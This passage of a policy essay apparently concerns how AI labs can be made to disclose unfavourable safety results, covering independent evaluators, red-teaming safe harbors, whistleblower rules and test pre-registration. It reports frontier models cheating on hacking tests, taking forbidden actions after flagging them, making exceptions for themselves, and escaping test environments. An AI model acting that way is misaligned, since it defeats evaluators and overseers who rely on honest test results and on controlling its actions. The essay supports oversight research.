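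A legal duty to give outside reviewers access would make them less dependent on developers' goodwill. SB 53 and, according to Morrison Foerster, the RAISE Act require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and to report how much outside evaluators were involved with each new model. But SB 53 doesn't entitle those evaluators to see anything in particular.

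OpenAI announced on the day California sued it that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing (Mills, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*). The timing suggests the company was thinking of its image, but the evaluators could still be useful. Their usefulness depends largely on whether they may publish findings OpenAI dislikes, and whether OpenAI can end the arrangement if they do.

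### Tests that the developer does not control

Outsiders can also test models, which makes a lab's reasons for silence matter less. The British government's AI Security Institute found that every frontier model it examined had tried to cheat in tests of hacking skill, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out. Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. A lab that had published such a result alone would have drawn all the press coverage, but the institute named several companies' models together, so no lab was singled out for its honesty.

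Private researchers have less protection. A company's terms of service may forbid attempts to break its safeguards, and it can close the account of anyone who tries. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue people who test a model in good faith and follow the usual rules for disclosing flaws. They also asked developers to promise not to close these researchers' accounts, with an independent body deciding who qualifies. Without this second promise, a company can quickly stop an unwelcome study by closing the researcher's account, even if it never sues.

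Companies that sign the EU's code promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find, provided that the evaluators respect users' data, don't endanger the public and follow the company's disclosure policy. That policy may not delay publication for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing the findings would increase the risk. Of the provisions described here, this promise deals most directly with harmful silence, but it binds only companies that signed and protects only evaluators of models with systemic risk, not everyone who studies a chatbot.

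A lab also loses its choice of which results to show when a tracker repeats the same tests on every major model and posts the scores. Readers can see how a model compares with its rivals, and whether a lab's newer models do worse than its older ones, even if the lab says nothing.

The operator of a tracker may have commercial interests. Frightening results can bring customers to a company that sells security testing, and a company that works for a lab may hesitate to rank that lab's models last. Readers therefore need to know who pays the operator, and other researchers need enough detail to check the scores by running similar tests. If a tracker becomes influential, labs will have an incentive to train their models to do well on its tests, so the operator will need to keep some tests secret or replace them regularly.

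### Protection for staff who speak

Employees know about results that no tester has thought to look for. SB 53 bars frontier developers from using contracts or punishment to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law's reporting rules. An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the report probably contributed to it. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter standard, that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with their directors every quarter.

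This protection covers few people and few subjects. It applies only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, though California's general whistleblower law protects others who report illegal conduct. The narrower protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not to a journalist. It would not protect an economist who believes a lab is suppressing a forecast of job losses, because that is not a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. It would also do little about DeepMind's clause against criticising the company, which restricts what staff can tell the public.

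The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions. In the EU, a general law protecting whistleblowers has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

The list of recipients is narrow because an official can receive a dangerous detail without spreading it, whereas a newspaper might print it. But the reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the attorney general has to produce only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027. If officials do nothing with a warning, the public may never learn that an employee gave one. Schuett and colleagues suggest an ethics board as a trusted contact for employees, provided it is independent of management. The board could advise a worried employee and take the case to the directors, but the company would still control what became public.

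### Registering tests before anyone knows the results

Readers could judge missing results better if they knew how many there were, and medicine has a way to count them. American drug companies seeking approval for a drug must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about their trials, including the ones that fail. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues used these files to trace 74 trials of antidepressants. The FDA considered 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published in journals. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made the drug look effective, and three were published as failures. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94 percent of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA considered only 51 percent positive.

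For AI, a lab would file an entry with an independent body before testing a finished model. The entry would list the test, the model version and the number of runs, and state what result would count as worrying. The body could keep any dangerous description sealed. After perhaps 90 days it would publish the entry, and the lab would have to attach the result, a redacted version or an explanation. Readers could then count the missing results and tell a lab that tested and stayed silent from one that never tested. In Dye's model, labs can hide bad results because readers can't make that distinction. Registration would also expose a lab that ran 27 versions of a test and reported only the best.

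Labs test their models constantly during development, and nobody would read a registry entry for every attempt, so the duty to register tests would make sense only for versions that a lab is about to sell or use widely in-house. A lab could also run a test in secret and register it only if it liked the result. This is hard for drug companies, whose trials involve hospitals and hundreds of patients, but an AI test may take an afternoon. Random inspection of a lab's computing records would make this riskier.

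Registration also needs enforcement. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues found in 2020 that 41 percent of the 4,209 trials they studied met the US legal deadline for reporting results, and more than a third had not reported at all. No frontier lab appears to register its safety tests in this way, so the case for doing so rests on evidence from other fields.

### Objections to mandatory disclosure

Reporting duties can produce long documents that contain very little information. Analysts for the California Assembly described SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. A lab can meet the duty to publish with its usual system card. Because it can also face a penalty for breaking its own safety framework, a careful lawyer will advise it to promise little. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which should discourage lies but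 gives a nervous company another reason to be vague.

Regulators could ask for numbers that are hard to pad, such as how many safety tests a lab ran and how many incidents it found. New York's new oversight office may be able to do this because it can add reporting and publication requirements by regulation. It is uncertain how much simple figures would help. In a 2003 study, Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell after Los Angeles made restaurants display hygiene grades. Daniel Ho and colleagues reanalysed the case in 2019 and attributed the apparent benefit to a salmonella outbreak that had distorted the figures. Published figures will protect people only if customers, insurers or officials act on them.

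A more serious worry is that labs will stop looking for faults. A lab that must report only what it discovers can avoid reporting by not searching its records, and the lab that searches hardest will look worst. The EU reduces this problem by requiring providers of the riskiest models to test them. SB 53 does so indirectly, because a lab breaks the law if it promises in its framework to look for a danger and then doesn't.

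Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before anyone else uses the reports. A pilot who accidentally broke a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though not after an accident or a crime. The scheme receives about 100,000 reports a year from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. AI regulators could offer labs similar leniency for faults they find and report promptly. But labs would be harder to keep anonymous than pilots, because there are so few frontier labs that the public could easily guess which one had lost control of several hundred agents.

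Some reports could also help attackers by explaining how a model escaped its test environment or which safeguard failed. The state laws already guard against this with redactions and confidential incident reports, and California restricts reports about internal use to officials with a specific need to see them. California lawmakers argued that releasing such reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to seal a report about an unfixed flaw, but a weaker reason to exempt every incident report from public records requests with no release date, because most flaws stop being useful to attackers once fixed.
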